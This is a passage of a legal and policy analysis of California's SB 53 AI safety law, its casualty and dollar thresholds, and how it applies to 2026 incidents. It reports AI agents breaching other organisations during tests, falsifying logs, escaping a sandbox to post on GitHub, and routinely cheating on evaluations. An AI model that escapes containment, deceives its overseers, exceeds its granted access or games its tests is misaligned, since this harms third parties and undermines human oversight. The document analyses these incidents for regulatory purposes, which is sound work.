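Two California Assembly committees, one on cybersecurity and one on privacy and consumer protection, held a joint hearing on August 10. The agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026), listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Cal OES and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, testified that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

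The word "threshold" suits incident types defined by an injury or a large loss better than it suits deception, which has no minimum harm and depends on a judgement about risk. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so the evidence of falsified logs was probably not part of any public reasoning at that point. Cal OES does not appear to have announced a new assessment since.

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. That is correct, but this was not an ordinary break-in by criminals, because the AI models carried out the attack. One of the legislature's findings, in the text AGORA reproduces, describes the purpose of reporting as letting the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The breach fits that purpose well, even though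 it may not fit the definition of a reportable incident. Courts use findings to resolve unclear words, such as "materially increased", but they can't use them to remove a requirement of bodily injury.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for an incident report when the act passed, and added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her first point suggests that the legislature set the reporting duty for a level of danger it did not yet see, in which case a year without reports might mean only that nothing bad enough had happened. Her second point is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot tell a company with nothing to report from one that has chosen not to report.

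The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has publicly accused OpenAI of violating a different duty. It claims that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the claim is right, OpenAI could face a penalty even though Cal OES did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable.

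### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

In July, Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September, he told Mission Local that the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, had been a mistake. He believed the breach "would have been covered by SB 1047" because that bill had several triggers for a report.

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm by any of four means. Two fit the Hugging Face breach well: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required deception or an injury. The developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning facts that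 gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

Yet SB 1047 also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of a critical harm, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable. A similar condition makes SB 53's deception provision hard to apply. Under either text, a lawyer for OpenAI could have argued in 2026 that a limited intrusion demonstrates little about the risk of a disaster. The argument would have been weaker under SB 1047, because the dollar threshold was half as high, the increase did not have to be "material", and nobody would have had to establish whether the agents had deceived anyone.

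Wiener is therefore probably right, but less certainly than his remark suggests. His claim also depends on the models having cost more than $100 million to train, because SB 1047 covered only those. OpenAI's leading models seem likely to have cost that much, though the company does not routinely publish their training costs.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a case for the vetoed bill that doesn't depend on how a court would have read "demonstrably increases". He told Mission Local that the bill's mandatory audits and its duty to take preventive measures could have helped stop such incidents. An auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May, when by all accounts no critical safety incident had yet occurred.

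### The Attorney General's investigation

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Mission Local reported it but did not identify the law it is based on, so the investigation's scope is uncertain.

SB 53 could support an investigation even if Cal OES was right about the reporting duty. Bonta could examine whether OpenAI kept the commitments in its published framework during the tests, including those on models that get around oversight, and whether its public statements about managing catastrophic risk were misleading. Neither inquiry would require a critical safety incident, but both involve catastrophic risk, so the casualty and dollar thresholds would still matter.

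Bonta may have other powers. KQED mentions an agreement he made with OpenAI when the company changed to a for-profit structure, but does not connect it to the breach. He might also use general consumer-protection law. Computer-crime law has no $1 billion threshold, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Applying a criminal statute to OpenAI would be difficult, though, because such offences generally require intent to gain access, which OpenAI apparently lacked.

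### The other cases of 2026

Other developers later disclosed similar events, and none appears to have met California's definition. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). No injury or very large loss is known, so only deception could have made these breaches reportable. The misconfiguration weakens the case for deception, because a model that takes a path left open by mistake has not necessarily subverted any control and may not have hidden anything.

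Mission Local reports that Meta disclosed its systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and that SB 53 did not cover the case. SB 53 also did not cover an incident in May in which autonomous agents, which Reuters tied to OpenAI only in September, took over a German website. The victim's location would not have mattered, since the law has no express territorial limit, but a hijacked website involves neither bodily injury nor $1 billion in damage. KQED describes another event, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The escape caused no reported harm.

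In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind among the developers that had disclosed no containment failure, and cautioned that the lack of disclosure did not mean nothing had happened. Any developer that discovered such a failure would apply the same four tests, including one whose agent got into a government system. Suppose an agent entered a Medicare portal and read thousands of patients' records. The exposure could be serious for the patients, but reading a record causes no bodily injury, and the act does not specify what a copied medical file is worth. The developer would have to report only if the agent had also deceived it in the way the act describes.

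KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that no equivalent public duty covers developers whose models do the hacking. If an agent steals customers' personal data, the company that lost the data may have to notify them, while the company that ran the agent does not have to file anything.

### Whether anyone has filed a report

Cal OES has a working portal where frontier developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, but Cal OES is required to review only those from frontier developers.

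As of December 2026, no developer's incident report appears to have become public, and nothing public confirms that Cal OES has received one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the reports are confidential. Snow's testimony shows only that Cal OES did not think the Hugging Face breach required one. The state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) lists Cal OES's first yearly summary as due on January 1, 2027. The summary might show whether any reports were filed, although it will be hard to anonymise if only one or two companies have filed.

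Cal OES may have learned about the breach from OpenAI's periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, though these cover only risks the company has assessed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, still lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needs to do.

### A report that depends on its own answer

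The government needs incident reports because developers know far more than it does about what their models can do. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a harmless incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. To establish that, someone has to investigate how the agents got out, how far they could have gone, and whether they would do it again. A regulator would want to ask these questions after receiving a report, but Arnold and Llerena object that the act requires the answers before anyone has to send one.

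When an incident has already caused serious harm, the developer can apply the test easily, but the state learns less from the report. If a model contributes to the deaths of 60 people, the state will know about the deaths long before the 15 days are over. A report could still reveal that a model was involved, which might not be obvious after a poisoning or an industrial accident, but it would not give the early warning that the legislature's findings describe.

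The rule also gives developers a poor incentive. A company that investigates a strange event thoroughly may find evidence that makes it reportable, while one that stops investigating after a day may never "discover" an incident. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois reduces this problem, because a company can't avoid the duty to report by putting off its conclusion. But the test still requires a belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company needs facts suggesting an increased risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about Hugging Face under that test.

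The legislators had a reason to require some sign of serious danger. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, Cal OES would receive so many reports of models taking shortcuts in software exercises that its staff could miss the important ones. But the Hugging Face agents had entered another company's systems. Hugging Face could establish this within days, and nobody needed to forecast casualties to recognise it.

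## What a number adds to enforceability

If anything, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion made it easier for the Hugging Face breach to go unreported. The case for having them is that they make the rest of the law easier to enforce. Put together from its usual parts, the argument has five premises:

1. A rule that lawmakers fix in advance costs less to apply than an open-ended one, and it gives companies fair notice.
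2. People outside the company can count deaths and dollars.
3. A bounded term keeps a company's duties in proportion to the danger.
4. A bounded term makes a law easier to pass.
5. A ban on false statements about risk needs a defined object, or nobody can tell which statements it covers.

Each premise is at least partly true, but the first two apply better to the other numbers in SB 53 than to the casualty and dollar figures.

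### A rule with standards inside it

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content courts settle afterwards. A ban on driving above sixty miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the resources each requires. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to determine the right content in advance. With a standard, people who want to comply have to guess at the content, and courts have to determine it case by case. A rule is therefore worth the extra work when it will be applied often. People are also more likely to follow a rule because they can easily find out what it requires.

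By that reasoning, catastrophes look like a poor subject for a rule, because they are rare and few companies could contribute to one in the way the act describes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. But companies apply the definition before any catastrophe happens, when they assess a model and when their safety staff decide whether a danger is serious enough to take to the Attorney General. Courts may never hear a case about a catastrophe, so they may never settle what a standard means. If the act had used the word "catastrophic" with no figure, each company would have chosen its own meaning, and the Attorney General would have had trouble showing that the choice was wrong.

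A numerical threshold therefore avoids some argument, mostly in the middle range of perhaps 20 to 200 casualties, where reasonable people would disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic would clearly count even without a threshold.

The number settles only one of the definition's conditions, though. "Foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "expert-level" assistance and "meaningful" oversight are all standards, and a company has to guess how a court would read each one. Readers also tend to remember the figure and forget the words around it. Brookings and a California Legislature analysis describe the casualty threshold as more than 50 deaths, leaving out serious injuries.

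The saving Kaplow describes also depends on lawmakers working out a rule's content in advance. The record does not show how the legislature arrived at 50 people or $1 billion, so this rule took unusually little work to write, and it may be a worse rule as a result.

### The numbers that somebody can check

SB 53 contains several numbers, and they differ in how easily anyone can verify them.

| Number in SB 53 | What it decides | Who can check it, and when |
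|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Which models and developers the act covers | The developer now, from its training logs; outsiders can estimate it |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Which developers have the heavier duties | Accountants now, from the previous year's books |
| 15 days | When an incident report is due | Anyone who knows when the developer discovered the incident |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion, as a forecast | Which risks a developer must assess and describe | Nobody, until the harm happens |
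| More than 50 people or $1 billion, after an incident | Whether the harm itself is reportable | Hospitals, coroners and insurers, within days or months |

Outsiders do get the computing figure wrong. Brookings writes that no current model meets it and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, contradict this. The claim also fits badly with Brookings' own list of companies under the act, because a company with no frontier model is covered only if it has started training one. But the Attorney General could settle this dispute by demanding the training logs and having an engineer add up the operations.

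The Attorney General can obtain a company's estimate of how many people an attack might hurt, and can show that the company made it carelessly, but has no record of a true value to compare it with. The harm figures would fail the outside verification test that the legislature set for defining who the act covers.

Even after a disaster, a casualty count doesn't show whether an AI model materially contributed to the harm. If 60 people die from a poison gas, hospitals can count them in a day, but investigators would need the attacker's exchanges with the model to show its contribution, and the developer may be the only party that has them.

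Outsiders can therefore count deaths and dollars, but mostly after a catastrophe, when SB 53 has little remaining effect. The act attaches no penalty to the catastrophe itself, and its most important duties apply beforehand.

### A severity with no probability

The definition specifies how severe a harm must be, but it requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" without setting a minimum probability.

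Suppose a developer has three models. Each could use information that isn't public to give an attacker expert help with a chemical weapon that would kill 60 people in one attack. The developer's staff estimate the chance of such an attack while each model is on the market. The expected toll in the table is that chance multiplied by 60, and the last column values each death at $10 million, a little below the figure American agencies use.

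| Chance of the attack | Expected deaths | Value of the expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | $6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | $600 |

All three models exceed the casualty threshold by the same margin. A developer would almost certainly have to treat the first risk as material, because few people would call a 1% chance of 60 deaths remote. The third probably falls outside the definition, because a reading of "material" that covered a one-in-a-million chance would exclude hardly anything.

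The second could go either way. The developer could argue that 1 in 10,000 is smaller than many risks that people accept without thinking about them. The Attorney General could answer that the people at risk never accepted this one, and that a filter costing less than $60,000 would be worth buying for a company with revenue above $500 million. The act's only guidance for choosing between these arguments is its instruction to construe the text liberally, which favours the Attorney General.

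A court might borrow from American securities law, where judges decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. On that approach, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 60,000 deaths (6 expected deaths) would be more clearly material than a 1 in 100 chance of 60 deaths (0.6 expected deaths). The figure of 50 would then be a minimum, and a larger disaster would count as material at a lower probability. This seems the most sensible reading, but the text doesn't require it.

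The answer also depends on how a developer divides up the risk. If a model offers a hundred routes to such an attack, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 1 in 100. The definition refers to "a" risk and "a single incident", so a developer could assess each route alone and find none material. Another developer with an identical model could combine the routes and report a catastrophic risk. The choice of period also matters, because a chance of 1 in 10,000 each month grows to about 1 in 280 over three years.

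Other regulators do pair severity with probability. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a failure that would bring down an airliner is acceptable only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can defend such estimates because they know how often individual parts fail. AI developers have no comparable record of attacks, so writing "1 in 10,000" into SB 53 would have made the text more exact but no easier to check.

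That is a fair reason to leave the probability open, but it also applies to the casualty figure, which requires a forecast that nobody can verify. A simpler remedy would be to require each developer to state in its published framework what probability it treats as material. The Attorney General could then hold the developer to that statement.

### The jump at the line

A common objection to thresholds is that a tiny change in the facts produces a large change in the legal consequences. Adam Kolber developed the idea in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber 2016) compares a smooth law to a dimmer, where each turn of the knob changes the light a little, and a bumpy law to an ordinary switch, which turns the light fully on or off at a single point. For example, some states add years to the sentence of anyone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school.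 A seller at 1,001 feet gets no extra time, though the sale is no less harmful.

SB 53 has a jump of this kind. If a poisoner uses a model's help to seriously injure 50 people, the developer has no catastrophic harm to report. A 51st serious injury would require a report within 15 days, although it adds no new information about the model. The legislature's findings, in the text that AGORA reproduces, describe a more gradual ideal, in which developers take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

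Kolber objects to how much changes at a legal line. The usual reply, that moving this one to 40 or 75 would only move the problem, answers a different complaint, about where the line is. He accepts that the law must draw lines, and that cheaper trials, limits on officials' discretion and fair notice can justify some bumpiness. A speeding law with an exact limit can still be fairly smooth if the fine is $10 for each mile per hour over it, but it is bumpy if the fine is a flat $100. The size of the jump therefore depends on what a legislature attaches to its number. Under SB 53, crossing the line means covering another subject in a document or filing another report. Illinois's SB 3444 would have granted immunity once a harm reached 100 casualties, so the 100th casualty could have left every victim without compensation.

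Where the line falls still matters, because a badly placed line produces larger errors when the jump in legal consequences is large. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines someone who must say which of a hundred women, lined up by height, are "tall". Without knowing whether the purpose is to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball, that person has no sensible way to choose. California's legislators knew the purpose of their line, but they left no sign that they compared the effects of drawing it at 50, 75 or 100.

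Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, defend all-or-nothing decisions against Kolber. They argue that a sliding scale works only if people can rank the cases, and that cases in the middle often have no agreed order. One of their examples, taken from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, compares a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park with six people shouting in a tight knot outside a government building. Neither group is clearly more of a crowd than the other.

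Their defence doesn't help much with deaths alone, since 60 deaths are plainly worse than 40. It works better for catastrophes that mix deaths, injuries and money. People could argue indefinitely over whether 30 deaths and $100 million in damage are worse than 45 serious injuries and $800 million. A smooth law would need an exchange rate between lives and property, which would be hard to get through a legislature. SB 53 avoids this problem by setting separate thresholds for casualties and dollars, but it leaves out incidents that fall just short of both.

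Before an incident, uncertainty about the toll makes the jump at the threshold almost disappear. Suppose a developer's central estimate for an attack is 45 casualties, with a two-in-three chance that the true toll would fall between a third of that estimate and three times it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the attack has about a 46% chance of causing more than 50 casualties. With a central estimate of 55, the chance is about 53%. Shading the forecast from 55 down to 45 therefore gains the developer very little, and a best guess of 45 does not exempt it under the definition.

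The tests for coverage are different, because a company can know which side of them it is on. Brookings reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", with companies training models with just under 10^26 operations or arranging their business to stay under the revenue threshold. SB 53 limits both tactics by counting later fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue, but a company can still stay just below either threshold.

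### Proportion, and the votes to pass the law

A severity threshold keeps the duties in proportion, which the list of three behaviours could not do alone. The list excludes whole kinds of harm, such as a rail collision caused by a model's error, but it includes theft by an unsupervised model, with no minimum amount. Without the figures, a foreseeable $5,000 online scam by such a model would count as a "catastrophic risk", and the serious assessments would get lost among thousands of trivial ones. The law needed some floor, though this reasoning supports a floor of 10 or 200 people about as well as one of 50.

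The evidence that the figures made the law easier to pass is weaker. SB 1047 had a dollar figure and was still vetoed. SB 53's casualty threshold fell between its July draft and passage, but it should have risen if legislators were trading a high threshold for votes. The California Legislature's analysis credits other features, describing the bill as narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch", with no particular standards for companies' safety plans. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose the final version.

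The definition did not win over industry groups either. When one California Assembly analysis was published, the trade association TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, though the committee's staff acknowledged that some groups had not had time to react to the latest changes. Governor Newsom said the act "does a little, not enough", according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The law's light duties seem to explain its passage better than its exact definition does.

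### An object for the ban on false statements

Consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive claims without listing the subjects they cover, so a ban on false statements can work without a numerical threshold. SB 53's ban is narrower because it covers statements about catastrophic risk, so its scope depends on how the law defines that term.

A defined term helps most with a company's internal estimates. Because the act fixes the size of the harm, staff at different companies who estimate the chance of more than 50 casualties are answering the same question. If one company's staff put the chance at 1 in 100 and the company then tells the public that its model poses no catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can compare the two statements. If the term were undefined, the company could say that its staff had meant something else by it.

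The lack of a stated probability reduces this advantage. If the staff had written 1 in 10,000, the same public statement might be true, because the risk might not be material. The Attorney General would do better to challenge statements of fact, such as whether the company ran a test and what the result was. Those are true or false regardless of anyone's forecast, and the casualty figure matters only in deciding whether the ban covers the subject.

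The ban may also make companies say less. In the discussion under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, one commenter argued that a company's safest course is to avoid the topic of catastrophic risk altogether. Others replied that the act protects reasonable statements made in good faith and requires large developers to publish their assessments anyway. The commenter answered that no duty to publish covers interviews and blog posts, where an executive can stay quiet. The objection seems right about interviews and blog posts, but investigators can do more with a published assessment, which large developers cannot omit, than with a remark on a podcast.

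### The enforcement record

New York's amended act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, so almost all the evidence on enforcement up to December 2026 comes from California. The clearest test came in February 2026, less than six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the act when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

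Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, a model at that level needed safeguards to keep it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI appeared to have released it without them. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so releasing the model without the required safeguards could be a violation.

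OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said the model had not shown that ability in substitute tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

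To decide the dispute, a court would first have to interpret a sentence in a company document, then decide whether OpenAI could clarify that sentence in the safety report released with the model. If the clarification changed the commitment, OpenAI may have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The court might also have to judge whether the substitute tests were good enough. It would not have to estimate how many people GPT-5.3-Codex could hurt, and the complaint would be the same whether the act's threshold were 5 people or 5,000. The casualty figure could matter only in setting the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

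OpenAI has since named its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its framework under SB 53, so a similar complaint about a newer model would have to be based on that document instead. The Midas Project's other public accusation, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, also depends on whether the company kept a commitment.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the act requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not break it.

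ARI draws a harsher conclusion from the same feature. Nothing in SB 53 stops a company from writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The act also has no systematic way to check compliance, so ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint instead came from outsiders who compared two published documents. Such comparisons work only when a company has made a promise specific enough to break, which gives other companies a reason to write vaguer ones. A casualty threshold does nothing to prevent this, but Illinois's yearly audits might once they begin in 2028.

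The other Californian matter is the Hugging Face hack, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating. The harm figures probably did play a part there, but only in the separate question of reporting, when Cal OES told legislators that the breach fell below the threshold.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, without a frontier AI law to enforce. The suit alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts and runs to more than 80 pages (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). It relies on the state's deceptive-practices statute and on older doctrines such as negligence, strict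 liability and public nuisance.

The accusation that a company hid what it knew about its product's dangers is close to what SB 53's ban on false statements targets. Florida asks for up to $10,000 per violation, so it would need 100 violations to match California's maximum for a single one, but it can also seek damages and a court order. Florida must prove carelessness for its negligence claim but not for its strict liability claim. None of these claims depends on whether any one incident could have hurt more than 50 people.

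## Harms that fall outside the definition

If Florida's Attorney General had to prove a catastrophic risk, he would find it hard to pursue most of the harms that scientists expect from AI. The definition covers only two of the eight risks in the International AI Safety Report reasonably well.

| Risk in the Report | Can the definition reach it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Only huge thefts or extortion by an unsupervised model | Many small losses; image abuse is not a listed behaviour |
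| Influence and manipulation | Hardly ever | A changed belief is neither an injury nor lost property |
| Cyberattacks | In part | Human supervision; doubt about lost business |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Attacks too small to meet the threshold; public information |
| Reliability challenges | Hardly ever | Honest errors are not a listed behaviour |
| Loss of control | Yes, if the harm is large enough | Gradual dependence on AI is not evasion |
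| Labour market impacts | No | No incident, no listed behaviour, no injury |
| Risks to human autonomy | No | The same |

### Fraud, abusive images and manipulation

Bengio and colleagues describe executives who sent millions to fraudsters who used AI-generated fakes, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. At $5 million per transfer, more than 200 transfers would have to count as one incident before the loss passed $1 billion. Humans also usually run these scams, so the clause on unsupervised theft doesn't cover them. The total loss from these frauds may be very large, but nobody has a reliable figure, partly because embarrassed victims often don't report them.

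For abusive images, the kind of harm is a bigger obstacle to meeting the definition than the number of victims. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Suppose a pupil uses a frontier model to make fake nude pictures of 60 classmates, and all 60 suffer severe psychiatric harm. A court might accept that as 60 serious injuries from a single incident. The incident would still fall outside the definition, because making the pictures is not murder, assault, extortion or theft, and a person directed the model.

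Manipulation can do great damage without injuring anyone. In one experiment with almost 77,000 participants, AI models shifted opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. But if an unsupervised model talked enough people out of voting to change an election result, the definition would not apply, because no one would be hurt and no property lost. The definition covers persuasion only when it is a means to another harm, as when a model tricks a clerk into sending it $2 billion.

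### Supervised hacking and unreliable systems

In November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. A person who makes the critical decisions almost certainly provides meaningful oversight, so the whole operation would fall outside the definition however much damage it caused, as the supervised theft of $2 billion probably does. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, nobody had reported a real-world cyberattack carried out by AI from start to finish. The Hugging Face breach has since provided a real case to which the clause on unsupervised attacks applies.

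Unreliable systems usually hurt people one at a time. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A patient who follows such an answer may die, but other patients get different advice at different times.

Errors could also happen together. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, though they have little evidence of this from systems in use. Suppose 300 hospitals run the same dosing agent, and one faulty update seriously injures 80 patients overnight. Like the rail collision, the incident would meet the casualty threshold but match none of the listed behaviours, though SB 1047's open-ended category might have covered it.

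### Jobs and autonomy

Labour-market effects meet no part of the definition. Employers who replace staff with software act lawfully, the change involves no incident, and lost future wages are even harder to describe as property than a factory's lost profits. The effects so far are also uneven. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, while national studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear effect on overall employment.

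A loss of skill can eventually cause deaths, but the definition doesn't cover it either. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI support for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. If some of them later miss cancers when the system is down, any resulting deaths would be spread over years and across different hospitals.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they no longer really make them. SB 53's evasion clause covers only the active kind, because a model would not have evaded anyone if a government willingly handed its decisions over.

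### Twenty incidents of 49 deaths

Suppose that in one year unsupervised models attack twenty hospital networks in unrelated incidents. Each attack kills 49 patients, injures nobody else and does little damage to property. Together the attacks kill 980 people, but none of them is a catastrophic harm under the definition. A single attack that killed 51 patients would be. The dollar threshold works the same way. Twenty unrelated attacks that each destroyed $950 million of property would cause $19 billion in damage, and all would fall outside the definition.

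The death threshold excludes less than it seems to, because the definition concerns a risk. After several attacks that each killed 49 people, a developer could hardly claim that an attack killing 51 was unforeseeable, so it would have to assess that risk. Each attack might also be reportable as a loss of control, which requires only one death.

Harms that happen one at a time, however often, don't make a mass-casualty incident more foreseeable. A thousand separate deaths from bad medical advice, for example, are no reason to expect that one piece of advice will kill more than 50 people, so the developer never has to assess the pattern as a catastrophic risk.

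If the act added incidents together without limit, every successful model would eventually count as a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer distinguish one model from another. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading chatbots, and any product used that widely would eventually contribute to more than 50 deaths, as cars do every day in the United States. A fixed period or a rate per user would avoid this problem, but the act has neither.

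### Deaths linked to chatbots

Deaths that families blame on chatbots are dispersed across separate cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* reports that seven more suits filed in California that year alleged four further suicides. Later cases concern Austin Gordon, who died at 40 (Cole, 2026, in *Tell Everyone*), and a woman whose mother told her story in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

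Some of the deaths were not suicides. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, died of complications of epilepsy in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication, according to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes lawsuits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a shooting at Florida State University. Two people died in each attack.

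Together these suits against OpenAI involve 13 deaths, and no single event killed more than two people. The count includes only deaths that led to a lawsuit and press coverage. It also leaves out suits against other developers, such as the one Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

No court appears to have found that ChatGPT caused any of the 13. OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case and blames misuse of the product. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. They cite research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. The research also suggests that such people tend to use AI more heavily, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

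The question still matters because so many people use these systems. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users showed clear signs of possible suicidal thoughts or plans in any given week. According to Outlook India, NPR applied that rate to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week.

The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 80,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect, so thirteen deaths are very weak evidence of its influence. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would add or prevent about 800 deaths a year, about 16 times the casualty threshold, but no one could detect an effect of that size from lawsuits.

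Even if a court held ChatGPT responsible for every death in these suits, the definition would not apply, because the deaths were separate incidents and the alleged conduct is not on the list. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that a group of suits, including the Habib family's, alleges manslaughter and the deliberate encouragement of suicide. California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder, and SB 53 lists neither that crime nor manslaughter. The Florida State shooting would fall outside the definition even with 60 victims, because the weapons clause doesn't cover guns.

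Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced the Habib suit and two others on October 16. The plaintiffs in the other two are alive and allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Psychosis could count as a serious injury, but two injuries fall as far short of the threshold as two deaths would. So SB 53 does not require OpenAI to assess or publish anything about psychosis or suicide, and it did not oblige the company to produce the 0.15% estimate.

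### Five past attacks

The attacks below all took place before the companies in question had a frontier model or without any known help from one. They are still a useful test of the figures because legislators presumably had this kind of event in mind. The last column assumes that people directed each attack and that a frontier model materially helped them.

| Attack | Casualties | Estimated loss | Above either figure? | A listed behaviour? |
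|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway sarin attack, 1995 | 14 dead, about 50 severely injured | Not the main harm | Yes, if deaths and injuries count together | Yes, with expert-level help |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 others ill | About $320 million for decontamination | No, on that estimate | Yes, with expert-level help |
| WannaCry, 2017 | None proven | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | Uncertain | No |
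| NotPetya, 2017 | None proven | About $10 billion | Probably | No |
| Change Healthcare ransomware, 2024 | None proven | About $3.1 billion | Depends which costs count | No |

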